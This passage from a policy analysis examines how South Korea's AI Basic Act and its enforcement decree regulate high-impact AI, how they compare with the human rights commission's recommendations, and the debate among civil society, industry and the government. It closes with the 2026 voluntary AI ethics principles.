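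A more awkward limit is that Article 37-2 doesn't apply to decisions that involve meaningful human review. Such review is good for applicants, and the commission's emphasis on autonomy supports it, but an applicant whom a human has rejected based on a software score can't use the article to find out how the software reached that score.

### What the AI Basic Act requires

The AI Basic Act may not fill that gap, because it mostly regulates those who supply AI rather than those who use it. It binds "AI business operators", which DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* divides into those who develop and provide AI and those who offer products or services built on someone else's AI. Public institutions can belong to either group. An organisation that only uses AI in its own work counts as a user, and the act protects users. The public body that bought the interview software would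 probably be a user, and its applicants would be affected persons.

**Transparency (Article 31).** Operators must tell users in advance that a product or service uses high-impact AI or generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. They must also label generative output. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) adds that operators must give clear notice when AI-generated sound, images or video are hard to tell from human work. But the advance notice goes to users, so the article doesn't clearly oblige anyone to inform a job applicant.

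**Safety (Article 32).** Operators of AI systems trained with computing power above a set threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, maintain a risk management system and report what they have done. These duties have little to do with the commission's main concerns, since a hiring tool or a welfare system can harm people with far less computing power.

**High-impact AI (Articles 33 and 34).** The *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025, in a translation published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research centre) lists ten areas in which AI can count as high-impact, and lets the government add more by decree. The ten include health care, medical devices, the use of biometric data in criminal investigations, hiring and loan assessments, public services and the assessment of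 school pupils. A system in one of these areas is high-impact only if it may also significantly affect life, safety or basic rights.

Operators must check for themselves whether their system qualifies, and can ask the science minister to confirm. Asia Economy reported in November 2025 that the draft decree would give the government 30 days to answer. The scope can be narrow in practice. Digital Today reported that the government considers road vehicles to be covered only if they are at Level 4 or above, meaning they drive themselves without relying on a human.

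Article 34 requires safety and reliability measures, including risk management, user protection, documentation and human supervision. This is the closest the act comes to the commission's demand for autonomy. However, it obliges the supplier to arrange for supervision, which doesn't guarantee that anyone at the hospital or employer will overrule the system.

**Impact assessment (Article 35).** Operators must try to assess the impact of high-impact AI, but the act sets no fine for those that don't. They still have a commercial reason to assess their products, because public bodies must favour assessed ones.

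Article 3 gives affected persons one right of their own. They can ask for a clear explanation of the main logic and principles behind an AI system's result, as far as this is technically and reasonably possible. This would help the applicant whom a human rejected. But the right appears among the act's basic principles, and DLA Piper lists no fine or ministry investigation for ignoring it.

The penalties are generally light. An operator that fails to give advance notice can be fined up to 30 million won. For poor labelling or missing safety measures, the minister must first investigate and order the operator to correct or suspend the conduct. The operator can be fined, again up to 30 million won, only if it disobeys that order.

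Even these fines are mostly on hold. The ministry planned a grace period of at least a year, with investigations only in exceptional cases such as deaths or human rights violations, according to Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content*. The grace period can end in January 2027 at the earliest. It doesn't affect Article 37-2, which belongs to a different law with a different regulator.

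### The commission's opinions on the act

The commission gave an opinion on the AI bill in 2023, though its exact demands are uncertain. In October 2024, four civil society groups, including the Institute for Digital Rights, submitted a joint opinion on the AI bills (인공지능 법안에 대한 시민사회 의견서) that attributes two demands to the commission. One was to make impact assessments compulsory, at least for businesses using high-risk AI. The other was to spell out the rights of users and of people whose data a system processes, with a procedure for repairing harm. The groups don't date these demands, which may come from the 2022 guidelines rather than the 2023 opinion.

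Eleven AI bills were before the National Assembly at that point. Only one provided for impact assessments, and it merely required an effort to carry them out. Another gave people the right to an explanation and to object to or refuse a high-risk system, but granted these rights to "users". The act that passed two months later covered both subjects, but less strongly than the commission wanted. It also required only an effort to carry out impact assessments, and it provided for an explanation to affected persons but no right to refuse.

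The commission tried again in December 2025, when the ministry was about to complete the enforcement decree, which fills in the act's details. Fifteen organisations summarised and endorsed its opinion in a joint statement, *The government must accept the National Human Rights Commission of Korea's recommendations* (2025). By their account, the commission objected that the duties on operators of high-impact AI did nothing specific for affected persons such as job applicants, patients and loan applicants. It wanted the decree to name more high-impact areas and include at least the uses that other countries ban, such as emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.

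The commission also proposed that suppliers keep records for ten years instead of five and reassess a system before any significant change to its functions. Under its proposals, public bodies could demand the documents behind an assessment, and human rights experts would join the National AI Strategy Committee and help carry out assessments. It wanted to lower the threshold for the safety duties from 10²⁶ training operations to 10²⁵ because no system in Korea had reached the higher figure.

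The government issued the decree on 21 January 2026, one month after the opinion. It is unclear which of these proposals it adopted, but it appears to have rejected what was proposed on affected persons. Sangchul Park argues that the ministry used the decree and other detailed rules to turn a law meant to protect affected persons into one that protects users, including businesses that build AI into their own services, from their suppliers. Park objects that developers must now protect sophisticated customers who often have more control over how a system operates than the developers do.

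Two later changes moved the law somewhat closer to the commission's position. An amendment that the National Assembly passed at the end of December 2025 strengthened the protection of "AI-vulnerable groups" in impact assessments. It also guarantees these groups a part in policymaking, as the law firm Shin & Kim explained in *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026). The groups consist of people who have difficulty using AI products and services, and a draft decree of May 2026 adds job seekers, farmers and women returning to work. The government reasoned that such people may lack access to expensive AI. This is a real problem, but it is separate from employers using AI to reject job seekers.

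### The dispute over the act

Civil society groups' most basic objection is that the act bans nothing. Most of its duties apply to a single high-impact category, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison of Key Aspects of the South Korea AI Framework Act* (2025) sets out, and it has no equivalent of the EU's category of prohibited AI. In their 2024 opinion, the four groups gave social scoring and face databases built from internet photographs as examples of what Korea should prohibit. They argued that banning a product becomes harder once companies have invested in it, and that delaying a ban also hurts the companies. Existing privacy law still limits some of these practices, but the airport case showed that it can permit uses many people would reject.

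The groups also found the high-impact list too short. The act as passed covers pupil assessment, one of the areas they had said were missing. It does not list emotion recognition, judicial decisions or elections.

The guidelines called for anyone harmed by AI to be able to complain to an authority, as people can under the EU's law. Under the Korean act, the science minister may investigate after a complaint, but only about labelling, safety and the measures for high-impact AI. A rejected job applicant who suspects discrimination has no clear claim under the act, because it probably doesn't cover the employer and contains no specific duty not to discriminate. The applicant would have to rely on older discrimination law or complain to the human rights commission.

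The act does not apply to AI developed or used solely for defence or national security. There is a case for secrecy here, since a public assessment of a weapons system could help an enemy. But the human rights commission criticised the draft decree for letting the heads of the intelligence service, the defence ministry and the police decide which systems qualify. It proposed that the National AI Strategy Committee review these decisions, which would allow secrecy without letting agencies exempt their own systems. Including the police is especially hard to justify, because they use AI on ordinary citizens.

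The ministry said in 2024 that it favored minimal regulation because Korea was still in the early stages of adopting AI, and that penalties needed social consensus. The groups replied that the harm had already begun, citing a November 2023 case in which an industrial robot mistook a worker for a box and crushed the worker.

Industry objects mainly to the cost and uncertainty. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, warned in its October 2025 opinion to the ministry that the duties on operators could hinder innovation and discourage investment. Sangchul Park argues more generally that AI causes different harms in medicine, finance and transport, and each field already has its own rules, so a single law tends to duplicate those rules or regulate too much. This argument is persuasive for medical devices, which already need approval, but less so for hiring, where no specialist regulator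 checks the software before employers use it.

In *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, favors tests of results over documentation. Such tests could serve the commission's aims as well as industry's. A supplier can produce perfect documents for software that passes 40% of men and 25% of women, but a test of the software's results would reveal the difference.

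The two camps also agree that developers and those who deploy their systems should have separate duties. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, asked for this in its comments on the draft decree (2025), complaining that the term "AI business operator" was too broad. The civil society groups had asked for it a year earlier, because most of the bills left it unclear whether a hospital was an operator or a user. They want the separation to give hospitals and employers more duties, which industry may well resist. According to Sangchul Park, the government's AI action plan also calls for amendments to address the act's structural flaws.

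Yang Seung-yeop, writing in 2025 about the act and social security, judged that the act combines the European emphasis on basic rights with the American emphasis on industry, but leans towards industry. Its stated purpose mentions human rights and dignity alongside national competitiveness. But the act has no equivalent of the article on preventing discrimination that the commission drafted in 2020.

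### The 2026 ethics principles

On discrimination and participation, the government's ethics principles come closer to what the commission wanted, but they have no legal force. Article 27 of the AI Basic Act provides for them. They succeed the science ministry's 2020 standards, as Jung Hyun-jung (2026) reported in *정부, 'AI 윤리원칙' 제정*, and a meeting of ministers approved them in August. *Republic of Korea AI Ethics Principles* (대한민국 인공지능 윤리원칙, 2026) describes them as voluntary norms that do not replace any law.

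They consist of three values (human dignity, the common good of society and the sustainability of humanity) and seven principles:

1. human-centredness
2. privacy protection
3. fairness and inclusiveness
4. accountability
5. safety
6. reliability
7. transparency

Unlike the main duties in the AI Basic Act, the principles address everyone involved with AI, including organisations that use it in their own work. They define affected persons separately from users. They also recognise all stakeholders' right to take part in discussions about how AI is developed and used, which answers the commission's original complaint more directly than anything in the act. The explanatory notes limit this right to giving views and having them considered, and it doesn't extend to the development of every individual system.

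The wording is often soft, even for a voluntary document. Those involved should "strive" to prevent bias and to allow human intervention where necessary. The sentence on remedies is firmer. They should establish who is responsible and see that victims get effective redress. Under the notes, the government should also make sure that public bodies don't shift responsibility to others through procurement or outsourcing. In the interview example, the public body couldn't simply blame its supplier, but an applicant couldn't sue the body for breaching the principle.

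The ministry made accountability a separate principle after receiving 116 written comments on the first draft it published in May 2026, Choi Hyo-kyung (2026) reported in *과기정통부, AI 윤리원칙 6년 만에 손질*.

ZDNet Korea reported that civil society speakers at a 14 August public forum on the second draft asked for more. Lee Ji-eun of the civic group People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy said affected people should know when AI is involved, take part in decisions and be able to object when it harms them. Lee also wanted companies to set up independent internal audits of AI's social effects. Hong Yoon-hee, who heads the disability organisation Muui, welcomed the draft's stronger recognition of disabled people as rights holders. But Hong thought the Korean word for "inclusiveness" could suggest charity and preferred an explicit principle of accessibility.

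Companies mainly wanted to know what to do. Kim Hyun-ju of the Korea AI and Software Industry Association said small firms have no ethics staff and usually ask whether a rule covers their service. Kim asked for a detailed handbook and an online advice service. An AI safety manager at Kakao, which runs KakaoTalk, welcomed a national standard but urged caution about disclosing training data, citing copyright and trade secrets.

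The ministry replied that the principles were soft norms and created no new duties for companies. It promised a handbook with practical examples in the second half of 2026, and a checklist for companies to use themselves. *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* (Lee Gyu-lee, 2026) cites experts who also saw the principles as closer to a declaration of values than to enforceable rules, and who expected their effect to depend on what each sector does with them.
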